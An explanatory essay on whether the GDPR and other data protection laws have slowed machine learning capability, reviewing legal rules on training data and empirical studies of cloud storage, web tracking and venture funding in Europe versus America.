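# Has data protection law slowed the growth of machine learning capability?

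## What data protection law requires and how its effect on AI can be measured

Data protection law governs how companies, public bodies and other organisations collect, store, use and share information about people. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive, keeping most of its principles but steeply raising the penalties. A number of countries and American states have their own privacy laws.

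In machine learning, a program acquires an ability from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Many of those examples concern people, such as photographs of faces, patient records, forum posts and conversations with chatbots, so a law that makes such data harder to get might slow the technology down. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), reviewed the empirical literature expecting modest effects at most. They concluded that the regulation does significant harm to innovation in Europe, though they also found serious flaws in several of the best-known studies. By contrast, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes the law as a framework "that encourages responsible innovation". But innovation includes new products,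 patents and start-ups, all of which are different from capability, meaning what a model can do on tests or tasks.

### How training works and where personal data enters

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine its output. Developers first cut text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Researchers have fitted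 "scaling laws" that relate the average penalty to the amount of data, the number of weights and the amount of calculation, called compute. In smaller, later stages, developers train the model on chosen examples of good answers and on tasks where people or programs score its attempts.

This procedure needs text, and text that people write contains a lot of information about people, even though the procedure doesn't require names or addresses as such. The EDPB separates first-party data, which a developer collects from the people concerned, from third-party data, which comes from elsewhere. Web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages, is the obvious source of third-party data, and it covers news sites, social media, forums and personal blogs. The owner of a scraper that simply follows every link it finds may have little idea what personal data it has collected. Companies that run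 a social network or a chatbot also have first-party data in their users' posts and chats. Other records, such as hospital files, reach a developer only if whoever holds them agrees to share them.

The EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a finished model's weights, because researchers have in some cases extracted it. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR does not apply to running a model if the developer can show that doing so involves no personal data, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

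### The GDPR rules that bear on training

Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can make a person identifiable. A post under a username can therefore be personal data, even if it is public. "Processing" covers collecting, storing, altering, using and erasing data, so a developer who copies web pages containing personal data, filters them and trains on the result is processing personal data at every step. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) make the buyer of a ready-made dataset responsible, in principle, for its own use of the data, and the scraper responsible for the scraping.

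Anyone who processes personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. A hospital can ask its patients for consent, but consent is close to useless for a web scraper, which has no relationship with the people on the page and often cannot tell who they are. Private developers therefore rely on legitimate interest. A proposed amendment would write that basis for AI explicitly into the GDPR, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report from KIberblick.

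A developer relying on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test. The first step is to name the interest, which must be lawful, precisely stated, and real and present rather than speculative. This is seldom the hard part. The EDPB gives building a conversational agent and detecting fraud as examples of interests that may qualify. For a general-purpose model whose uses are not yet settled, the EDPB recommends that the developer describe the aim of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific.

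Next the developer must show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would serve it as effectively. If a model that involves no personal data could reach the same goal, the personal data was not necessary. On this reading the necessity step should not reduce capability, since it rules out personal data only where an alternative works equally well. But how good the alternative has to be is open to argument. A footnote in the EDPB's 2024 opinion quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's highest court, who wrote in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents that an alternative need only "perform adequately". Under that looser standard a developer might have to accept a somewhat worse model. The choice of standard will matter more as synthetic data (training data produced by a model or a program)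 improves.

The last step is a balancing test, in which the developer weighs its interest against the rights and interests of the people whose data it uses. Sensitive data and children's data weigh more heavily against the developer. People's reasonable expectations also matter. In the EDPB's example, users can expect scraping on a content-sharing site that is open to all, has no rule against scraping and warns them that it may happen, but not on one that blocks scrapers by technical means and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data. If the balance goes against the developer, extra safeguards can change the result, such as leaving out risky sources or letting people join an opt-out list before collection starts.

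In one of the EDPB's worked examples, a developer that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no extra measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a developer of a text model generally can, if it keeps to freely accessible pages that people have plainly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and publishes its sources. The second developer's approach looks much like a cautious version of current industry practice. The wording may still change, since the EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

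The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 applies whatever the legal basis. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not reuse it in a way incompatible with them. A shop that holds addresses for deliveries cannot simply use them to train a model. Article 6 lists what to consider in judging compatibility, including how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect the people concerned. The principle presumably restricts organisations with old stores of records more than a scraper that collects data for training from the outset.

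Data minimisation means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The EDPB states outright that the principle does not forbid training on large volumes of data. But developers should leave out personal data that the model does not need, for instance by filtering out phone numbers and social security numbers by their format, and by skipping sites that are used mainly by minors or that clearly refuse scraping. A site can refuse through a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs what not to copy, or through a test that only a human can pass. Skipping the sites that refuse probably reduces capability the most, because a model may learn quite a lot from a whole website but learns next to nothing from phone numbers.

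People also have rights against the developer. Where the legal basis is legitimate interest, anyone may object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. A person can demand erasure if, among other things, the data is no longer needed, the processing was unlawful, or an objection has succeeded. These rights are far easier to honour before training, when the developer can simply delete a row from the dataset. The EDPB accepts that, with current technology, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. A strict erasure order could therefore mean retraining, which is very expensive for a large model.

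Article 9, which covers special categories of data, is the rule that fits web-scale training worst. It prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions apply, for example, where the person has given explicit consent or has manifestly made the data public. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that if an organisation collects a set of data in one block and cannot separate the items at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Taken literally, that would seem to make any broad crawl of the web unlawful. To avoid that result, the EDPB relies on an earlier judgment on search engines, in which the court applied the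 prohibition to the operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can cover sensitive data collected by accident, provided that the developer filters beforehand, deletes what it finds and keeps the model from revealing the rest. It adds that this is not a general exemption.

A national data protection authority can fine a company that breaches these core rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €4 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, and €20 million for a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, four times what it takes in a year. Fines must be proportionate, so no regulator is likely to impose that much on a start-up, but a founder or investor who reads Article 83 may still worry. Authorities can also order a company to restrict or stop its processing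 of personal data, which a firm whose product is a model may well fear more than a fine.

### Other privacy laws, and copyright

The other laws that come up most often differ from the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since January 2020, applies to businesses above certain size thresholds. They may collect personal data without first establishing a legal basis, but must stop selling it when a consumer opts out. The act doesn't cover much of what people have made public. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers only bodily identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but its rules are severe. A company must get a written release before collecting them, and people can sue for fixed damages of $1,000 or $5,000 without proving any loss. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, is the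 most similar to the GDPR, with a list of legal bases and fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. It has no general legitimate-interest basis, so companies rely more on consent, although it permits reasonable use of information that people have disclosed themselves.

Data protection law is often confused with copyright. Copyright protects an author's expression, while data protection law covers information about living people, whoever wrote it. A list of names and phone numbers, for example, is full of personal data but may have no copyright. A developer that buys a licence from a newspaper has dealt with the paper's copyright but still needs a legal basis for using personal data about the people in the articles. The two areas of law overlap in practice when publishers use robots.txt files to opt out of crawling. A publisher may do this purely to protect its revenue, but the file still counts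 in the GDPR's balancing test because it affects what the people on the site could expect. The loss of training data because of such files is therefore weak evidence of what privacy law has done.

### What would count as a constraint

A law constrains capability if the best model scores lower on a fixed set of tests than it would have if the law had never passed. Let C(t) be the actual score at time t, and C₀(t) the score without the law. While scores are rising, the gap between them is also a delay. If developers would have reached today's score six months ago without the law, the law has delayed them by six months. The difficulty is that nobody can observe C₀(t). The answer also depends on whose best model is measured. European developers could fall well behind while the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models anywhere, stayed where it would have been without the law.

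Most of the evidence concerns something other than capability. Some studies measure how much data organisations hold or process, and others count firms, deals and money raised. Other evidence compares when products reach Europe and when they reach other places. A change in any of these measures does not necessarily mean that models are weaker. A firm may delete data that it never used for training. A start-up that fails for lack of funds may have been building on somebody else's model, which is no worse after the start-up closes. A chatbot that reaches Paris four months after New York has the same capability in both cities.

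Martin and von Grafenstein similarly distinguish "impact mechanisms", such as the supply of data and of investment, from innovation itself. They accept that a decline in the mechanisms does not prove a decline in innovation. One study in their review examined how California's privacy law, the CCPA, affected companies that sell voice-controlled AI. After the law passed, firms with large stores of their own data gained more in customer satisfaction and financial performance than firms without, because the law restricted the trade in data on which the others depended. This result is bad for small firms, but it is not evidence that the best voice assistant got worse, and that assistant may even have improved.

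### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to find out whether a law has hurt companies is to ask them, as the German digital-economy association Bitkom has done every year. In 2019, 14% of the companies that answered said the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail, or kept them from starting, in the previous twelve months. In every survey since 2020, the figure has been at least 56%. Martin and von Grafenstein take these numbers seriously but note that they do not measure the size of the loss or prove its cause. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that official reviews of the law rely on figures that are partial or record only perceptions. Their own literature review covers research only up to March 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

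Economists mostly use difference-in-differences instead. They compare how much a group affected by the law changed with how much a similar, unaffected group changed. Suppose the average European firm and the average American firm each store 100 terabytes of data before a privacy law. Two years after the law, the European firm stores 130 terabytes and the American firm stores 150.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
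|---|---|---|---|
| European firms | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| American firms | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Europe minus America | 0 | −20 | **−20** |

The estimate is the European change minus the American change, or (130 − 100) − (150 − 100) = −20. The law has left the average European firm with 20 terabytes less than it would otherwise have had. Comparing European firms only with their own past would have missed this loss, since their data grew. Comparing the two continents only after the law would have given the wrong answer if they had started from different levels. The estimate assumes that, without the law, European firms would have changed by the same amount as American ones, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the law.

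That check does not help if something else affects the American group at the same time as the law. Suppose a boom in AI investment, unrelated to European privacy rules, added 20 terabytes to what the average American firm stores. Without the boom, the American figure would also have been 130 and the estimate would have been zero, so the whole "fall" in Europe is growth in America. This is a real concern for the GDPR because American spending on AI also took off in the years after May 2018. When a study reports that Europe has some percentage less of something, the European number may not have gone down at all.

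The method makes the opposite error, understating the law's effect, when the law also affects the comparison group. Article 3, in the GDPR's *CHAPTER I General provisions*, extends the regulation to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it, or monitor their behaviour there. Many large companies also find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Suppose that both firms would have reached 160 terabytes without the law, and that it reduces the European firm's total by 30 and the American firm's by 10, because the American firm follows the same rules at home. The figures in the table are the same as before, so the estimate is still −20, but the true effect on the European firm is −30. If the American firm also loses 30, both end at 130 and the method finds no effect, even though the law has cut both firms' data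 by nearly a fifth.

So the same four numbers are consistent with a law that had no effect and with one that left European firms with 20 or 30 terabytes less data. Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence from outside the table. The 1995 directive already contained most of the principles, so a comparison of the periods before and after May 2018 measures the change from the old European law to the new one. It cannot show what would have happened without any data protection law.

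The effect of data protection law on frontier models is nearly impossible to measure by comparing existing models, because there is no control group. A developer typically trains one model at great expense and sells it around the world. If European law led it to leave data out, users in Texas and Berlin got the same weaker model, and no unaffected version exists for comparison. Comparing developers under different laws hardly helps, because there are few of them and they also differ in money, chips and staff. A more direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the restricted data and once without it, and measure the difference in capability.

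## The GDPR and the data that European firms store

The most direct evidence on whether the GDPR left firms with less data comes from cloud billing records. Cloud customers pay for the storage and computing power they use, so their bills record how much data they keep each month. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used such records from one of the largest providers (unnamed) for 2015 to 2021. In their February 2026 revision, European firms stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less compute than comparable American firms two years after the law took effect.

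### How the comparison works

The provider's records measure storage in gigabytes and compute in core-hours, so eight processor cores running for five hours use 40 core-hours. The records do not show where a firm's customers are, so Demirer and colleagues classified firms by the location of the data centres they used before the GDPR. They labelled firms that used only European centres or only American centres accordingly, and excluded firms that used both as multinational. These labels match the headquarters on file for 98% of firms. British firms count as European because the UK was still in the EU in May 2018 and later kept nearly the same law. The storage estimates cover about 16,300 European and 16,400 American firms.

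The difference-in-differences regression compares each firm with its own past and allows a separate time trend for every combination of industry and earlier cloud use, so the result cannot come from Europe having more small software firms, for example. In the two years before the law, the groups moved together. Afterwards a gap opened slowly, averaging 12.9% for storage in the first year and 25.7% in the second. These figures are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large gaps; the exact figure for the second year is 22.7%. The main analysis stops in March 2020 to exclude the effects of Covid-19 and California's new privacy law. When the rest of 2020 is included, the storage gap reaches 37% and begins to level off.

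Martin and von Grafenstein cite an estimate that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, so the gap does not necessarily mean that European firms held less data than before.

Firms' use of compute fell along with their storage, which suggests that they did more than delete old files nobody opened, since deleting unused files should not have affected compute. Among firms that used both services, the ratio of storage to compute fell by 13.1%. The records don't include the content of the files. A gigabyte of customer profiles is recorded in the same way as a gigabyte of factory sensor readings, to which the GDPR would usually not apply, and nobody can tell from the bill whether a firm ever meant to train a model on either.

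### From less data to higher costs

Much of the cost of the GDPR comes from security, legal advice, answering people's requests and the risk of a fine, none of which appears on a cloud bill. The cloud prices these firms paid did not rise in Europe relative to America, so Demirer and colleagues infer the law's cost from firms' behaviour. If firms cut back on data relative to compute by more than prices can explain, they are acting as if data had become more expensive.

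Turning this into a number requires a production function, a formula for how much a firm gets out of what it puts in. The one they use combines compute (C) and data (D) into a quantity they call information (I):

I = (ωC^ρ + αD^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ω is how productive compute is in a particular firm, α is the weight on data, and ρ determines how easily compute and data can replace each other. Economists usually restate ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In this formula σ is the same whatever amounts the firm uses, so it is called "constant elasticity of substitution". When σ is near zero, a firm needs the two inputs in almost fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs frames and wheels. If σ is very large, the firm buys whichever input is cheaper.

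A firm that keeps its costs as low as possible will then choose its inputs, at prices p_C and p_D, so that

log(C/D) = constant + σ log(p_D/p_C) + σ log ω

If data becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute, a firm with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.4 raises its ratio of compute to data by just under 4%.

Estimating σ requires price changes that do not result from the firms' own choices. A firm about to do a lot of computing may look for cheap compute, which would make firms seem more responsive to prices than they are. The study therefore uses list prices at the data centres where each firm was a customer ten months earlier. The estimates are 0.44 for software firms, 0.41 for other services and 0.32 for manufacturers. All are well below 1, which means that data and compute are strong complements and a firm short of data cannot easily make up for it by using more compute. These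 figures describe ordinary business computing, such as web shops and accounts, and are a poor guide to how far a developer of language models can substitute one for the other.

After May 2018, the equation sets the price of data for European firms at (1 + λ)p_D, where λ is the extra cost due to the GDPR. To isolate λ, Demirer and colleagues assume that each firm's own technology did not change, and that without the law the productivity of compute would have grown at the same pace in Europe as in the same American industry. They attribute any remaining shift in C/D to the law. λ averages 22.4%, slightly above the "around 20 percent" that the National Bureau of Economic Research reported from the earlier version of the paper in *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* (2024). The increase was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

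The estimated increase in the cost of data depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and data. If σ is 0.4, an 8.4% rise in the ratio of compute to data implies that data became 22.4% more expensive. If σ were 0.8, the same rise would imply an increase of only about 11%.

The 22.4% increase in the cost of data raised firms' total costs by a much smaller percentage. Data makes up only 23.0% of the cost of information, with compute making up the other 77.0%, and information is a small part of what a firm spends. Had firms changed nothing, the cost of information would have risen by an average of 4.2%. They shifted slightly towards compute, which limited the rise to 3.9%.

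| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of information | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Information spending as a share of revenue | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production cost | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The last row is roughly the product of the two above it. Scaled up to the whole euro area, it amounts to €18.1 billion a year. This figure excludes fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and the value of any projects that firms gave up. It also excludes any benefit from better protection to the people whose data the firms hold.

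A 22% increase in storage costs would hardly matter to a company that trains language models. Ten trillion tokens of plain text take up roughly 40 terabytes, which costs very little to store compared with the compute needed to train on them. A rule that kept some of the text out altogether might matter a good deal, but an economic model that treats the law as a surcharge on storage can't measure that effect.

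### Does the gap survive other samples?

Since the records come from one provider, a European firm that moved its files to a competitor would look as if it had given them up. Demirer and colleagues reran the comparison on several narrower and wider samples, with these results for the second year:

| Sample | Storage | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | −25.7% | −15.4% |
| Firms with no other cloud provider | −25.8% | −17.0% |
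| Start-ups | −42.4% | −20.2% |
| Firms that host websites with the provider | −42.1% | −24.1% |
| Firms that do not | −17.4% | −6.0% |
| Firms of unknown industry included | −15.1% | −11.3% |

The result for firms with a single provider is reassuring, but less so than it looks. The authors identified these firms with a market-research database, which was right only about 64% of the time when they checked it against the provider's own customer list. The gap is larger among start-ups, which rarely have servers in their own offices. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because European firms moved data back to such servers. European firms were also less likely than American ones to leave the provider altogether.

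The split by website supports the view that the GDPR caused the gap. Firms that run websites collect data about their visitors and had to rethink how they asked for consent, so the law should have affected them more, and their storage did fall further behind. But in the last row, adding firms whose industry the provider does not know roughly doubles the sample and reduces the storage gap to 15.1%, so the main estimate depends a good deal on which firms are included.

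Another check compares countries. If the law caused the storage gap, the gap should be wider where the regulator is stricter. It was 6.3 percentage points wider in countries of above-median strictness, but the standard error was 4.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The measure of strictness is also weak, since it comes from a 2008 survey of how firms saw their regulators. A clear result would have been stronger evidence than most of the other checks provide, because few rival explanations predict that the gap would vary across European countries with the strictness of their data protection authorities.

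### Three objections, and how far the revision meets them

Martin and von Grafenstein think it plausible that a gap exists and likely that the GDPR obstructs the use of data, but they reject the study as evidence for either the slowdown or the cost estimate. They criticize the 2024 version, so their objections may not all apply to the revision.

Critics first object that the GDPR regulates the processing of data, which includes computation as well as storage. If the law raises the cost of both, a change in the ratio between them is a strange way to measure its burden. The revised paper concedes that some provisions affect computation, but maintains that the burden on data is much larger. It also shows that if both costs rise, the method recovers (1 + λ_D)/(1 + λ_C), where λ_D and λ_C are the proportional increases in the costs of data and compute. If the law made compute 10% more expensive,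 the true increase for data would be 1.224 × 1.10 − 1, or about 35%, rather than the published 22.4%.

The algebra is correct, and it shows that the method does not exaggerate the cost for this reason. It does not answer the deeper part of the objection, which is that firms hold back because they believe something is forbidden or cannot find out whether it is. Demirer and colleagues reply, in effect, that λ can include a firm's beliefs about enforcement and its dislike of risk. This is partly right, but a manager who cancels a project on a lawyer's advice is not responding to a slightly higher price for each gigabyte, and the decision cannot be described in the model any other way. The objection applies only to the conversion of the measured 25.7% gap into money, not to the gap itself.

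The objection about manufacturing is harder to answer, because a law about personal data ought to affect a software company more than a maker of machine parts, whose personal data is probably mostly about staff and customers. Yet storage fell behind by 40.4% among manufacturers, 25.3% among software firms and 18.0% among other service firms, and compute by 32.2%, 15.0% and 10.0% respectively. In a 2019 survey of German firms, which Martin and von Grafenstein cite, complaints that the GDPR had complicated innovation were most common in finance, media and professional services.

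A new part of the revision's appendix addresses this puzzle. US census figures suggest that manufacturers use more data than most people think, and that personnel records are among the data they most often store digitally. Demirer and colleagues also suggest that less sophisticated firms may have complied by keeping less data. Their theoretical explanation is that, with output unchanged, a 1% rise in the cost of information should reduce a firm's use of it by σ̄(1 − s) per cent, where s is information's share of total cost and σ̄ measures how easily labour and equipment can replace it. They argue that the fall should be largest in manufacturing because s is smallest there.

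Their own numbers do not support this. They take σ̄ to be 0.17 in manufacturing and 0.83 in software, so the formula gives 0.16 for manufacturing and 0.73 for software. Multiplying these by the increases in the cost of information, 2.5% and 5.3%, predicts that the use of information falls by 0.4% among manufacturers and 3.9% among software firms. The measured fall was larger among manufacturers, and both predictions are far smaller than the measured gaps. The values of σ̄ come from French firms between 1995 and 2007 and may well be wrong, but σ̄ would have to be above 13 to produce a fall of 32% in manufacturing. So either the GDPR works mainly through something other than a modest rise in costs, as its critics believe, or something else held back European manufacturers' use of the cloud.

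Martin and von Grafenstein suggest AI investment as another possible cause. It accelerated in the United States from 2018 and more than doubled by 2020, while in Europe it stagnated and even fell. Because AI projects need a lot of storage and compute, the American boom could have opened a gap around when the GDPR took effect, even without the law.

The revised paper does not discuss this explanation, and its checks do little to exclude it. Parallel trends before May 2018 cannot rule out a boom that began that year. Controlling for trends by industry does not remove the boom's effect either, because those trends are common to both continents. The cost estimate assumes that compute would have become more productive at the same pace in Europe as in America, which would be false if there was such a boom. Even the census evidence on manufacturers fits both explanations. If American factories were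 among the keenest adopters of data technology, their cloud use may have grown faster for that reason alone.

European firms became less data-intensive relative to American ones, but this does not rule out the AI boom as an explanation. AI needs a lot of compute, so the boom should have raised American firms' compute per gigabyte and made European firms look more data-intensive by comparison. However, the study counts ordinary processor cores, while AI training runs largely on graphics chips. A machine rented for its graphics chips enters the figures only through its few ordinary cores, so the figures would include all the stored training data but miss much of the computing. A stronger test would compare European firms that hold a lot of personal data with those that hold little, but the provider's records do not allow this. The nearest substitute is the split by website, which supports the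 GDPR as an explanation. The law most likely accounts for part of the gap, but these records don't show how large a part.

### Cookies, trackers and consent

Web tracking provides a second source of evidence on the same question, and its timing is much more precise because researchers can measure it from week to week. Many websites let other companies follow their visitors, often with third-party cookies, which are small files that an outside company places in the visitor's browser. According to the studies that Martin and von Grafenstein review, tracking fell sharply in May 2018 and then largely recovered over the next six to eighteen months.

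Lefrere and colleagues found that European news and media sites served European visitors an average of about 87 third-party cookies just before the law applied and about 32 just after, but the average then rose to about 58. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the number of outside technologies used by European websites fell by about 15% and was close to its old level by the end of the year, though the number of advertising tools stayed about 6% lower. Miller, Lukic and Skiera found slower growth rather than a fall.

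One major reason for the recovery is that most people click "accept". Estimates of the share who refuse tracking range from about 5% to 15%. Those who remain can be easier to follow than before, because some privacy-minded users who once disguised their activity now opt out instead. But consent depends on who is asking and for what. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid found that when a large telecom company had to ask its customers again, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%. Only 4.7% agreed to let it use their location, and 3.5% to let it share data with third parties. Such low rates are a much bigger problem for a new firm that needs to obtain data from others than for a company with millions of customers.

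Martin and von Grafenstein attribute part of the recovery to regulators' tolerance of consent banners designed to steer people towards "accept", which arguably break the law. If they are right, the small effect reflects how authorities have enforced the GDPR so far, and stricter enforcement against these banners could still reduce the supply of data.

These findings are somewhat hard to reconcile with the cloud study, in which firms with websites had a much larger storage gap than firms without, and the gap was still growing in the second year, when tracking had mostly recovered. Both results could hold if firms kept collecting data but deleted it sooner, since the GDPR also limits how long they may keep personal data. It is equally possible that something besides the law affected the results. Either way, browsing records are mostly used in systems that choose advertisements and recommendations.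 Language models learn from text, and the number of cookies on a news site doesn't affect whether a developer can copy its articles.

### The firms outside the sample

Demirer and colleagues had good reason to exclude multinationals. The GDPR covers only some of a multinational's data, and the firm can respond by moving files or whole operations to another continent, so it belongs in neither group. The researchers expect a smaller than average effect on multinationals, because the largest firms in their sample faced the smallest rise in costs. That prediction extrapolates from large domestic firms, and it covers the cost of holding data but doesn't measure what anyone could build with it.

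The exclusion removes the companies that matter most for frontier models. Google, Meta and Microsoft have data centres on both sides of the Atlantic and hold much of their data on their own machines, so an outside provider's bills would not record it. The dates are also a problem, since the main analysis ends more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. A European manufacturer that kept 40% less data in 2019 may have missed the chance to train a system to predict machine faults or customer orders. But the developers of the most capable models were collecting their text from the public web, and these figures don't include the data they held.

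## Venture funding and start-ups after the GDPR

A young technology company usually spends investors' money for years before it makes a profit, so a law that makes investors hesitate can keep the company from starting. Venture capital funds and wealthy individuals known as angels supply the money in rounds in exchange for shares. Commercial databases record the date and size of many rounds, and economists have used them to look for an effect of the GDPR. These economists consistently find that Europe fell behind America in the number of deals after May 2018, although their estimates of the gap vary considerably. Their studies did not measure what the start-ups were able to build.

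### Fewer deals than in America

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) gave the earliest estimate, using 21,726 funding rounds between July 2017 and September 2018 from the database Crunchbase. It compared the change in the weekly number of rounds after 25 May 2018 in 24 EU member states with the change in the American states. Relative to American start-ups, European ones closed 17.6% fewer deals and raised 39.6% less in a typical deal.

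The paper emphasizes the damage to new companies, which have the least money for lawyers. Deals fell by 19.0% for companies up to three years old, but by 29.5% for those older than nine years, with no clear effect for companies in between. This pattern is odd if compliance costs caused the decline.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, used these figures in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) to report a drop of "more than 50 percent". It probably multiplied the two results, since 0.824 × 0.604 = 0.498. The multiplication is not valid, because the 39.6% comes from a regression on the logarithm of deal size. In such a regression, a round of $500,000 counts as much as a round of $500 million, so the result describes the typical deal and not the total. When Jia and colleagues directly estimated the money raised in each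 state and industry group, they found a fall of 26.5%, also relative to America.

In 2021 the same authors published a longer version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, in *Marketing Science*. It added a second database, VentureXpert, and extended the period studied to January 2014 through April 2019. The fall in the number of deals was now 26.1%, and about 31% for start-ups that depend heavily on data, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS.

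The longer period probably explains part of the increase. The 2018 paper's baseline was the ten months up to May 2018, when investors had already known the text of the GDPR for more than a year. The published article found that deals for consumer-facing start-ups had begun to fall after the EU adopted the law in 2016, so the 2018 paper measured the fall from a level that was already somewhat low.

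In the published article, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) also compare Europe with a group of other countries that includes Canada, Israel, India and Japan. They report that Europe fell behind this group by a similar amount, which a boom in the United States alone could not have caused.

Comparing Europe with America exaggerates Europe's loss if investors moved their money from one to the other instead of withdrawing it. Suppose each has 100 deals a month and investors shift ten of them from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 deals and America 110, so Europe has 18% fewer than America although it has lost only 10% of its own. Jia and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2018. Such a shift hurts European founders, but the worldwide total is still 200 deals.

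### American investors

European start-ups depend on American venture capital because Europe has relatively little of its own. Venture investment in the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). An American fund considering a company in Berlin has to judge whether the product complies with the GDPR, which national authorities enforce in different ways. A German fund can judge this more easily, so one would expect American funds to pull back more.

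The most recent test of this idea is the current version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), which covers deals from 2014 to 2019. Its triple-difference design compares changes over time across both industries and continents. Suppose deals in data-heavy industries fall from 100 to 90 in Europe and rise from 100 to 120 in America, a gap of 30. In other industries, they stay at 100 in Europe and rise from 100 to 115 in America, a gap of 15 that presumably has little to do with privacy law. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two gaps, a loss of 15 deals. Using this method, the paper estimates that funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries.

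This calculation removes the effect of a general boom in American venture capital, but not the effect of a boom in data-heavy American industries such as AI. An April 2025 draft of the same paper (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) included "AI" among the keywords it used to classify start-ups as data-related. Martin and von Grafenstein's objection to the cloud study, that American AI investment began to grow rapidly in 2018, therefore applies here too.

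The project's first draft was Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019), *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*. Leccese later joined as an author, and since the April 2025 draft Jia has left and Seo has joined. The definition of an affected deal has also changed, which is one reason several different percentages are cited.

| Version | European deals counted | Compared with | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2018 | All | All American deals, from July 2017 | 17.6% |
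| *Marketing Science*, 2021 | All | All American deals, from 2014 | 26.1% |
| Summary by Jia and colleagues, 2021 | Those with foreign investors | American deals with foreign investors | 22.2% |
| Draft, April 2025 | Those that American investors led | American deals that European investors led | 20.6% |
| Latest version | Those with American but no European investors | Other industries, and America | 19.2% |

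The April draft contains more detail, though its numbers come from the older design. Its coefficients imply that American-led deals fell by about 25% for data-related start-ups and 15% for others. The fall was about 23% for companies that had never raised venture capital before the EU adopted the law, and 16% where an earlier lead investor was investing again. The gap reached 26% during the first ten months and had narrowed to about 15% by the end of 2019. Uncertainty probably caused part of the initial shock, since many start-ups depended on large platforms such as Google and Facebook, which announced only around May 2018 how they meant to comply.

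European investors also seem likely to have pulled back somewhat, though this is less clear. The draft's results show a 13.0% fall in the deals they led, significant at the 10% level, and an 8.8% fall in deals with only European investors, significant at the 5% level. However, the draft describes the 13.0% fall as statistically insignificant, and the NBER summary repeats this.

Jia and colleagues estimate that the GDPR cost $1.58 billion a year in lost investment. They applied an estimated 10% drop to the roughly $55 million that deals with American participation brought each member state in an average month, then multiplied by 24 states and 12 months. The estimated drop is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

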